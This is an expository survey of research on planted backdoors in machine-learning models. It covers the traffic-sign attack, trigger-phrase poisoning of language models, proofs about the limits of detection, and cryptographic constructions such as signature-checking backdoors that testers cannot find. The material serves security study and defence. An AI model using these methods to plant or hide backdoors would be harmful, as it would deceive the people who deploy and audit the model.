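# Whether planted backdoors can be told apart from ordinary adversarial vulnerability

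## What a planted backdoor is, and what telling it apart would mean

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden response that somebody deliberately built into it. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, the trigger, and then it produces the behaviour the attacker chose, the payload. Many researchers call this a trojan. The risk arises because people download weights from public repositories, pay outside firms to do the training, or train on text and images from the open web, and a stranger can interfere at each of these points.

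Someone inspecting a suspect model would look for a trigger, an input that reliably produces bad behaviour. Models that nobody has tampered with also misbehave on specially constructed inputs, so such an input may be a sign of sabotage or an ordinary weakness of a trained network. Telling the two apart means finding something that only sabotaged models have.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Researchers discovered the ordinary weakness first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to a picture that would most increase an image classifier's error. They found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network mislabel the picture. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

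An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that looks the same after the change, but that the network no longer labels as a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute this to the largely linear way in which networks combine their inputs, which lets thousands of tiny changes, each invisible, add up to a large one.

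An attacker has to compute an ordinary adversarial example afresh for every picture, which makes it rather unlike a trigger. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, closed much of that gap. They looked for one small pattern $v$ that changes the label $\hat{k}(x)$ of most pictures $x$:

$$\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x) \quad \text{for most } x.$$

Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a picture's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then trims the total back to a size limit. With a limit of 10 units of brightness per pixel, in pictures whose brightest values average about 250, a single pattern changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 test pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Shuffling the order of the pictures produced new patterns that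 had little in common with the old, and a pattern computed for one network often changed labels on others.

These universal perturbations push images towards whichever label is easiest to reach, whereas a backdoor usually has a payload that the attacker chose. Clean models also contain natural backdoors, which are small reusable patterns that send most inputs to one particular label, and these make the difference smaller.

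### Weaknesses that somebody planted

The idea of a backdoored neural network goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described the trigger as a "secret, attacker-chosen property" of the input. Its best-known example is a traffic-sign detector. The researchers started with 8,612 images of American signs and added copies with a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom of the sign. They labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits and trained the network on the mixture.

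The resulting detector scored 89.3% on unaltered signs, against 90.0% for a clean one, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would not have noticed anything wrong. When the square was present, it misclassified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Gu and colleagues contrasted this kind of backdoor with adversarial examples, which they called "bugs in non-malicious models".

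In language models the trigger can be a phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added a few hundred poisoned documents to the training text. Each began like an ordinary document, continued with the trigger phrase and ended in random gibberish. Every model trained with 250 of these documents learned to write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

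*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) gives a definition that covers both cases. A backdoored model performs two tasks, the one its owner wanted and one the attacker added, and it switches to the attacker's task when the trigger is present. The definition doesn't require anyone to tamper with the input when the model is used. For instance, a model might rate every film review that contains a certain name as positive, and an innocent reviewer could set off the backdoor by mentioning that name.

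### Ways in, and what an inspector can see

Both examples rely on poisoning, or altering the training data. Poisoning is the most familiar method, but an attacker who controls the training has others. Gu and colleagues allowed for an attacker who sets the weights by hand, and showed that multiplying a few chosen weights strengthens an existing backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered with the training code instead, in a scenario where the attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

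The subtlest way to plant a backdoor is to rig the random numbers that training normally starts from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) described an attacker who does this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, changing nothing else and running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. A client who audits every training example and every line of code would find nothing wrong.

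The US standards agency NIST sorts attacks similarly. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), backdoor poisoning and model poisoning separately. These categories work well for someone who knows what the attacker did, but an inspector usually has only the finished model. The inspector has either black-box access, which means submitting inputs and reading outputs, or white-box access, which includes the weights as well.

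### Four questions that are easy to run together

"Can you detect a backdoor?" may mean any of the following.

1. Does this model contain a planted backdoor?
2. Is the trigger that a search has recovered the planted one?
3. Does this particular input carry a trigger?
4. Can someone remove the behaviour without answering the other questions?

An inspector can sometimes judge a model without seeing a trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA launched in 2019. It describes the programme's two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running any inputs. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that produces a suspected payload.

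An inspector who uses trigger inversion can correctly conclude that a model is backdoored but still misidentify the trigger the attacker planted. A backdoored model may also respond to patterns the attacker never chose, called unintended triggers, and the search can find one of those instead. The trojan detection competition that Mazeika (2023) describes had separate tracks for deciding whether a model had a trojan, predicting the target label and reconstructing the trigger.

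Judging an input is another task, and it is easier in one respect because the inspector has the input as well as the model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task because earlier proofs had shown that some backdoors are undetectable from the model alone. In its setting, the defender receives either a clean function with a random input or a backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

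Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. Their simplest illustration is a program that adds numbers, with wraparound past some maximum, and gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, without revealing which sums the program gets wrong.

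The same idea works against a backdoor because the defender never has to trust the model's answer on the input the attacker prepared. It does require an assumption about the world, for example that the correct answers roughly follow a linear or polynomial formula. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal unsolved for the large networks in use.

### What might be different about a planted backdoor

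Researchers have proposed or tested six differences: origin and intent, the trigger's secrecy, size, strength, and robustness to small changes, and the traces it leaves inside the model. Some of these are properties of the model that a sufficiently able inspector could determine from the weights. Others are facts about the model's history, so two models with identical weights could differ in them.

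Origin and intent are facts about a model's history. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor vulnerability by four properties: the model is accurate, some transformation of the input leads it to the wrong label, the same transformation works on most inputs, and a person would still classify the altered input correctly. The definition doesn't mention an attacker. On their account, injected backdoors differ from natural ones only in that someone tampered with the data or the training. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) takes the same view of backdoors in models that read program code. IARPA's programme defined trojans as deliberate, but its final report concedes that natural trojans blur the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one.

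An example from Christiano and colleagues shows that a backdoored function can carry no trace of its history. The functions in the example output 1 on a single input and 0 on every other, and the attacker may choose the clean function after learning the trigger. The attacker picks the clean function that outputs 1 on the trigger, then makes the "backdoored" version by moving the 1 to another input at random, which changes the output on the trigger from 1 to 0. In both the clean and the backdoored case, the inspector receives a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with a random-looking input. The two cases are statistically identical, so the inspector could not determine which function came first even with unlimited computing power.

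**Secrecy** depends partly on the model's history and partly on the model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) stress that anybody can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, while their backdoors need a secret key. Who holds the key is a matter of history, but a test could use how hard it would be to work out a trigger from the weights, which is a property of the model. Secrecy can also be lost. In one of their constructions, a person who sees a single triggered input can activate the backdoor on any other input.

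The size of the change to the input looks like the most promising thing to measure, because an attacker can train a model to respond to a tiny one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a single-pixel trigger in a model for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For inputs with d features, Goldwasser and colleagues contrast natural adversarial changes of size about √d with planted ones of size about d raised to a small power. With 10,000 features and a power of 0.1, that is 100 against 2.5, ignoring constants.

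But attackers don't have to make their triggers small. Tao and colleagues compared an injected patch that covered 4.6% of the picture with a natural one, in a clean network, that covered 0.9% and sent 93.8% of test pictures to its target label. This is only one pair of examples, and the comparison is slightly unfair because an attacker chose the injected patch, while an optimiser searched for a small natural one. But any real scanner has the same problem if it measures known triggers in one group of models and optimised triggers in the other.

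**Strength** means how often a trigger produces the payload and how confidently. Researchers usually measure confidence by loss, a number that falls as the model gives the payload a higher probability. The success rates already quoted are similar, at 90% for the yellow square, up to 94% for universal perturbations and 93.8% for the natural patch. They come from different networks and tasks, but they give no reason to expect that a high success rate alone will identify the planted trigger. Loss is a finer measure and could still distinguish between triggers that all succeed about nine times in ten.

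**Robustness to small changes** could be evidence for or against a planted backdoor. Souly and colleagues measured how exact a trigger had to be by trying similar-looking phrases and counting how often the model ignored them. In a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, the similar phrases mostly had no effect. The traffic-sign backdoor, trained on squares pasted in digitally, still worked with a real Post-it note. A planted trigger may have to be exact or may tolerate variation, depending on how the attacker trained the model, so a test based on robustness has to specify which of the two it is meant to detect.

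**Internal traces** are facts about the model itself. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. They could find these neurons because they knew the trigger. An inspector who didn't know it would need to know how often clean networks contain neurons that respond to one odd feature and little else.

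### How much an alarm is worth

That last difficulty is general. Calling a trigger small, or a neuron odd, makes sense only by comparison with clean models, and somebody has to say which clean models and in what proportions. This is the reference distribution. Once it is fixed, the quality of a test has a simple measure, its distinguishing advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{flag} \mid \text{clean}].$$

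A hypothetical scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 78% of clean ones has an advantage of only 0.12 (0.90 − 0.78). An advantage of zero would mean that it does no better than guessing.

Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner checks 10,000 models. It flags 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 7,722 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 7,812 flagged models have a backdoor, so even though the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor only from 1% to about 1.15%. If the scanner doesn't flag a model, the probability falls to about 0.46%.

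The advantage is also an incomplete measure. A scanner that flagged 13% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones would have the same advantage of 0.12. It would miss most backdoors, but each alarm would raise the probability of a backdoor from 1% to nearly 12%. Both rates matter, and so does the reference distribution of clean models used to measure the second. If the clean models in the test were unusually well behaved, the scanner will produce more false alarms on ordinary ones.

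The same measure defines "undetectable" precisely. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no test, however long it runs, has more than a small advantage against it, and computationally undetectable if no test that runs in a feasible amount of time does.

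## General proofs about what a detector must assume

A test's advantage depends on which clean models it is measured against, so every detector must assume something about what clean models look like. Three groups of researchers have studied whether a detector could work without such assumptions and, if not, which assumptions would be enough.

### Hats and tennis balls

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) starts from the training data, and its attacker poisons a small share of that data, typically around 1%.

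Most earlier defences treated the altered examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, which deals with samples that somebody has partly corrupted. The guarantees in that field depend on specific assumptions about the honest data, such as that it roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues make their case with two examples. In the first, they pasted generated images of hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, which kept their correct labels. The trained model then tended to answer "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. Hats also appear in ordinary photographs. In the second example, which involves no attacker, a model trained on the ordinary ImageNet collection will often answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a tennis ball to a picture of another object.

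Someone who has only the data would find that hats go with one label and tennis balls with another. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without strong assumptions about the data, triggers are "fundamentally indistinguishable" from features that were already there. They argue from examples rather than proving a theorem. The examples are enough to rule out a detector that catches every possible trigger, but they don't show that a yellow square on a stop sign is hard to find.

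They also sort existing defences by what each one takes for granted:

- **Separation inside the network.** Some defences look for outliers among the network's internal activations. An attacker who knows this can build a backdoor whose examples blend in.
- **The shape of the trigger.** Others search for a small trigger, and a hat isn't small.
- **The effect on accuracy.** Another approach assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones. Poisoned examples with correct labels can break this assumption.
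- **Well-supported features.** Some methods guarantee that no attack below a certain size can work, provided that the model can manage with features that appear in many examples. Real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few, so in practice the guarantees cover only small attacks.

### The backdoor as the strongest feature

A detector has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". Its strength is how much one more training example with the feature improves the model on other examples that have it.

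To make this exact, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average margin on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the score of its closest rival, and the average excludes any example the model trained on. The strength is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding a few more pictures of it quickly improves the model on that breed. Sky and grass are weak features. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than any other feature found in the same number of examples, when a fixed fraction of the poisoned examples is present (half, in most of the experiments).

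Khaddaj and colleagues justify this assumption by the attack's success. A model trained on no poisoned examples should not respond to the trigger, and one trained on all of them must, so the margin has to rise steeply somewhere in between. That is correct, but the assumption also requires the steep rise to occur at one particular point, and to be steeper there than for any competing natural feature.

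Nobody can list all the features in a dataset, so the method works with the examples directly. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data. For every example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts its margin from which training examples were present. The formula's weights measure how much each training example helps the network classify that example. Poisoned examples all train the network to respond to the same trigger, so they should help one another more than the examples in any other group of the same size do. The paper proves that the group with the most mutual help is exactly the poisoned set, provided that the linear formulas are accurate and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than competing features.

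Finding that group exactly is computationally intractable in general, so they ran a greedy search from many random starting points, scored each example by how often it appeared in the results, and deleted the highest-scoring 10%.

They tried this on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one attack, the trigger cut accuracy from 86.6% to 19.9%. After the deletion and retraining, the model scored 85.1% with or without the trigger. In all eight cases, the retrained model scored at least 83% on triggered pictures and lost 1.6 to 3.3 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. An older method they ran for comparison did slightly better on six of the attacks but much worse on one of the others (71.3% against 84.7%).

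These are good results for cleaning a poisoned dataset, but they don't show whether the method can detect poisoning, because all eight datasets were poisoned. The method deletes a fixed share of the examples whatever it finds, so it would also delete a tenth of a clean dataset.

### When the strongest feature is something else

The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments, even though the attack there was among the most effective, with 5% of the training pictures poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues checked the assumption by ranking the examples by estimated strength and computing how often a poisoned one ranked above a clean one, which would be 50% by chance. The figure was at least 97% in seven experiments but only 60.9% in this one. Each network was trained on 50% of the data, and half of the poisoned pictures were apparently already enough to teach it the trigger fully, so an extra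 one changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the figure to 99.3%. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by looking at pictures they knew to be poisoned, which a real defender couldn't do.

The ranking can be accurate even when the attack rarely succeeds. In another experiment, the trigger produced the payload only 16% of the time, and the ranking was still 99.9% correct.

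In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea by tracking how quickly a network learned the poisoned pictures from seven kinds of attack. The network learned some faster than clean pictures and others more slowly, so they call the strongest-feature view "correct in context" but incomplete. Their evidence is indirect, because learning speed isn't the same as the value of one extra example. Still, a trigger that the network learns slowly is unlikely to be the strongest feature in the data.

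Nor does a more conspicuous trigger have to be a stronger feature. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied linear classifiers and varied the size $a$ of the trigger in the training data, keeping the trigger used in the later attack fixed. For one standard loss they prove that the model's reliance on the trigger follows a curve of the form

$$\frac{A a}{B + C a^2},$$

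where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. It rises to a peak and then falls. A very large trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model hardly has to adjust its weights for them. They saw the same rise and fall in a deep network trained on two of the CIFAR-10 classes.

The remaining possibility is that a natural feature is stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues' own example of a strong feature, the rare dog breed, is natural. They reply that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to target the planted one instead. This is a sensible answer for someone who wants a safe model, but it leaves open whether a supplier tampered with the data, because the method looks for the most exploitable feature, whether or not anyone planted it.

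### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about backdoor detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setup, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$ and planted ones from another, $P_b$. A fair coin flip decides whether all $N$ training examples are clean or each is planted with probability $\gamma$. Someone trains a model on these examples. The detector receives the model and some additional clean examples, and must decide which of the two cases occurred.

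Its risk $R$ is the probability of a wrong answer. In the terms of the previous section,

$$\text{advantage} = 1 - 2R,$$

so a risk of one half means an advantage of zero. A detector counts as having error at most $r$ only if its risk stays below $r$ for every allowed pair of clean and planted distributions.

The allowed pairs need some restriction, since no test can separate two identical distributions. Pichler and colleagues allow only nearly disjoint pairs, meaning those whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$ for a small $\beta$. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The researchers also help the detector by letting it see the training data and know $P_0$ exactly. If detection fails even then, it also fails for someone who has only the finished model.

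By the paper's no-free-lunch theorem, no such detector can guarantee a risk below one half if there are infinitely many possible examples and $\beta$ is above zero. If the number of possible examples is finite, the training set must be larger than roughly the square root of that number before any guarantee is possible.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose each clean example is a ticket drawn at random from a trillion numbered tickets. The attacker secretly picks a list of a billion tickets and draws the planted examples only from it. In a training set of 1,000 tickets, hardly any number will come up twice, so the set looks just like 1,000 fair draws. A detector given the list could catch the attacker, but it has to work for every possible list, and averaged over all of them the planted tickets look fair. In this case, the proof's formula gives a risk of 49.95% or more for at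 least one list, even if every training example came from that list.

Pichler and colleagues calculate how much data real datasets would need with $\beta$ at 0.001 and a permitted risk of 10%. CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, would need at least $10^{3697}$. Adult, a table of census data, would need at least a billion rows. Only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, has a realistic minimum.

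The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every kind of data and every kind of attack. The numbers above don't estimate how much data is needed to find a sticker on a stop sign, because the calculation counts every possible arrangement of pixels as a possible picture, and almost all of them are noise. In the proof's hard case, the clean data have no structure. There is also no trigger or payload, because the definition only requires planted examples to come from a different distribution.

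### What remains possible

Detection works when there are few enough possible examples. The method counts how often each one occurs in the training set, compares the counts with the known clean frequencies, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. If there are only ten possible examples and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, about 26,500 training examples are enough to keep the error under 10%, by Pichler and colleagues' formula. For Iris, the same formula gives more than $10^{13}$ rows, while the impossibility bound is only a few dozen, so neither theorem covers the wide range of sizes in between.

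Another positive result concerns an inspector who has the training set and a supply of clean examples but doesn't know either distribution. Such an inspector can do almost as well as someone who knows both if and only if clean examples are enough to learn how to recognise data from elsewhere. Whether they are enough depends on which attacks the inspector has to allow for.

The theorem does not rule out detectors aimed at known kinds of attack, because it lets the attack be chosen after the detector. It shows that for any given detector, some attack defeats it, which is much weaker than showing that a single attack defeats every detector. If the inspector knows both the clean and the planted distribution, a test that compares their likelihoods gives the lowest possible error, and that error can be small.

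Pichler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy detector that examines the data along only one direction. An attacker who knows the direction can alter half of 150 examples and move the classifier's boundary without changing the spread along that direction, so the detector's test finds nothing unusual. A detector that examined the perpendicular direction would catch the shift, but the attacker could then adapt to that detector.

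They advise designers to state which attacks a detector is for and to assume that the attacker knows how it works. They add that almost all published defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false-alarm rate for clean ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) is closer to what they recommend. In its scenario, an authority uses a pool of clean reference models to check a company that trains models for others. The paper explicitly assumes that the planted data lie outside the clean distribution. It acknowledges that the range of possible attacks of this kind is open-ended and that its experiments could cover only some of them.

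### A trigger drawn at random

Christiano and colleagues drop the training data altogether and let the attacker write the function directly. As their one-input example in the previous section showed, an attacker who knows the trigger before choosing the clean function can make the two cases identical. Their game prevents this by fixing the order of events:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from an agreed class.
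2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. A coin decides whether the defender gets $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender sees the whole function and has to say which case it is.

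The random trigger restricts the attacker, but the Alignment Research Center's companion article, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, explains that without some such restriction the defender could only guess.

With this restriction and unlimited computing time, the defender can detect the trigger by learning the original function. The backdoored function differs from the original on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, so its answers on random inputs are nearly all correct for the original. The defender takes about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random examples, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Each such sample has at most a one in five chance of including an input where the backdoored and original functions differ. The defender repeats the process with new examples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the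 input if the vote disagrees with the function under inspection. This works because the trigger was chosen at random, independently of the original function, so the learner's guarantee for random inputs applies to it.

How well it works depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, written $d$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones, and it also governs how many examples a learner needs. The best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

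$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The proof shows that the constant lies between about ½ and 15. If $d$ is 1,000 and the functions may differ on one input in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, and a good attacker can hold any defender to about 99.95%.

When computing time doesn't matter, defence is as hard as learning in the sense that the same flexibility makes both hard. If every pattern of answers is possible on a set of inputs, the attacker can flip the answer on the trigger alone, and the defender can't infer the original answer from the answers on the other inputs.

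ARC notes that the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore hold only if the backdoor changed the network's output on far fewer than one in a billion inputs. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time, so no one could run it as it stands.

### Defence that is easier than learning

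Learning a class of functions and defending it are no longer equivalent once the defender has to finish in a reasonable time, which for theorists means polynomial time. An efficient program can defend any class that an efficient program can learn, using the voting method above, but some classes can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues' example, which they admit is contrived, is a large collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. No efficient program can learn one of these functions from examples, but the defender wins by never raising an alarm, because the attacker has no similar function to swap in.

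Decision trees are a more natural class, and small enough to work through. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, that gives the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and no question repeats on a path. Then a leaf reached after $k$ questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs.

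The defender counts the questions and raises the alarm if there are too many. In an example with trees of at most 64 leaves, the alarm is set at ten questions.

*False alarms.* In a clean tree, each leaf at depth ten or more receives at most one input in 1,024. The tree has at most 64 leaves, so a random input reaches a leaf that deep at most 64/1,024 of the time, or about 6%.

*Missed triggers.* Suppose that the backdoor changes fewer than one input in $2^{20}$, about a million. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth $k$ in the original tree and at depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one. The inputs that reach both of these leaves are at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of the total, since together the two paths ask at most $k+k^*$ different questions. The trees disagree on every one of those inputs, because each leaf gives a single answer and the answers differ on the trigger. So

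$$2^{-(k+k^*)} < 2^{-20}, \quad\text{which means}\quad k + k^* > 20.$$

The trigger is a random input relative to the original tree, so $k$ is nine or less at least 94% of the time. In those cases $k^*$ is at least twelve, and the alarm goes off.

The test works because a backdoor that fires very rarely needs a long path through the tree to pick out its trigger. Running the test takes as long as running the tree once and requires no examples. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, meaning one that examines how the function arrives at its answer. As far as they know, nobody has settled whether an efficient program can learn such trees from random examples alone.

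The game compares triggers only with random inputs, not with adversarial examples. A clean tree may well have a leaf at depth fifteen that gives a wrong answer. Random inputs seldom reach that leaf, so it adds few false alarms. But someone searching for an input that fools the clean tree could find one that reaches it, and the test would flag that input exactly as it flags a planted trigger.

The idea also does not carry over easily to other classes. For formulas built from "and" and "or", a defender might look for a gate whose inputs form a combination that rarely occurs. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a backdoored formula in which every combination occurs at every gate at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a rare combination, but the defender would have to know which rewriting to try.

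Goldwasser and colleagues show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that removing a backdoor from a suspect model can't in general be more efficient than learning a clean model from scratch. It can be for some classes of functions, because the defender can query the suspect model on chosen inputs, while a learner has only noisy random examples.

### Where obfuscation defeats the defender

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for general programs if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Their proof covers circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates about as expressive as neural networks.

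The clean circuit in the proof computes a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like random bits to anyone without its secret key. The attacker passes the circuit through an obfuscator, a program that scrambles a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it started from. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" version that works on every input except the trigger, hard-codes the wrong output bit for the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

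The proof uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the *correct* answer written in. It behaves exactly like the clean circuit, so obfuscation hides the difference between them. It differs from the backdoored circuit in one written-in bit. The correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key, so the defender can't tell whether the attacker has flipped it. Since no efficient test can separate the third circuit from either of the others, none can separate the clean circuit from the backdoored one.

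A defender with unlimited time would win easily, because the two circuits differ on only one input among $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. A defender who had the original key would also win easily. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. The construction also requires the attacker to write the function directly, because Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoned labels alone can't protect a trigger rule from reconstruction in this way.

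The broad pattern doesn't seem to depend on the trigger being random. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a game in which the attacker chooses the inputs. Defence is still possible in that game when the VC dimension is limited, and cryptography can still make it impossible.

### What each proof treats as clean

| | What the defender judges | What counts as clean | What makes detection possible |
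|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | Examples in a training set | The data before the attack, including any natural triggers | The trigger is the strongest feature |
| Pichler and colleagues | A trained model, with an extension to single inputs | A model trained on draws from one distribution, which may be any at all | Few possible examples, or a restricted set of attacks |
| Christiano and colleagues | One input, with the function in hand | Any function in the class, on a random input | A random trigger, and a class simple enough to learn or inspect |

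In all three papers, something "clean" can still have exploitable weaknesses. Khaddaj and colleagues' clean data already contain the tennis ball. Pichler and colleagues define a clean model by the source of its training data, so it may be as fragile as any other model. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker pick the clean function, which could already give any number of wrong answers.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) proves its backdoor undetectable against a reference distribution of clean models that need not match what any honest training process produces. The proof requires only that any sound detector would have to pass those models as clean. An inspector who knows how the supplier should have trained the model can compare it with a narrower reference distribution, and this kind of proof doesn't by itself rule out a test based on that comparison.

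## Backdoors proved undetectable in simple networks

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can't be detected even by comparing the model with those that honest training would have produced. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm wants to sell applicants a small change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval. It also wants the backdoor to stay hidden however the bank tests the model.

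### Two ways of training the same model

The definition involves three algorithms.

- **Train** is the agreed procedure. It takes labelled data and returns a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1.
- **Backdoor** takes the same kind of data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret key.
- **Activate** takes any input $x$ and the key, and returns an input $x'$, within a fixed distance of $x$, that $\tilde h$ classifies the other way.

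The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the outputs of Backdoor and Train with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the security parameter (roughly the length of the key) as that parameter grows.

The reference distribution therefore consists of the models that Train might return, given its random choices. Those models may well have natural adversarial examples, so finding one in the suspect model doesn't count as detection. Under this definition, the attacker must keep triggered inputs extremely rare in ordinary data, because otherwise a simple accuracy test would expose the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning usually fails this standard, since existing statistical tests detect its traces.

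### A signature hidden in the input

The simplest construction adds a secret checksum to an existing network. It splits the numbers in the input into $n$ groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. If the results match a secret pattern, the added part replaces the network's output with whatever answer the attacker wants. An input matches by accident with probability $2^{-n}$, but someone who has the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group.

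The secret pattern is stored in the network's weights, so anyone who reads them can copy it. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem for the attacker with digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures for messages and a public key that checks them. Someone who has only the public key can recognise a valid signature but can't forge one.

The attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the desired answer, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ that may or may not be a signature. The backdoored model is

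$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only the public key is in the model. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs the content and the desired answer, then writes the signature into the input, which changes at most $n+1$ bits. A tester who only submits inputs will never find a valid signature, so the model behaves exactly like the original in every test. This works for any model, and the proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist.

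Someone who reads all the weights may well notice that part of the network checks signatures, and could correctly conclude that the model has a backdoor. They still can't find a trigger, an input on which the two models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a four-layer network can do the checking, which makes the model look more like an ordinary trained network, but they couldn't prove that this hides the backdoor.

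The construction is also **non-replicable**, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Because anyone may be able to find ordinary adversarial examples in the model, the definition compares someone who has only the model with someone who can also request triggered versions of any inputs they choose. The backdoor is non-replicable if the requests give almost no better chance of producing a new adversarial example. The proof shows that the person without access can imitate the requests by generating their own pair of keys, putting their own public key into the model, and signing whatever they like.

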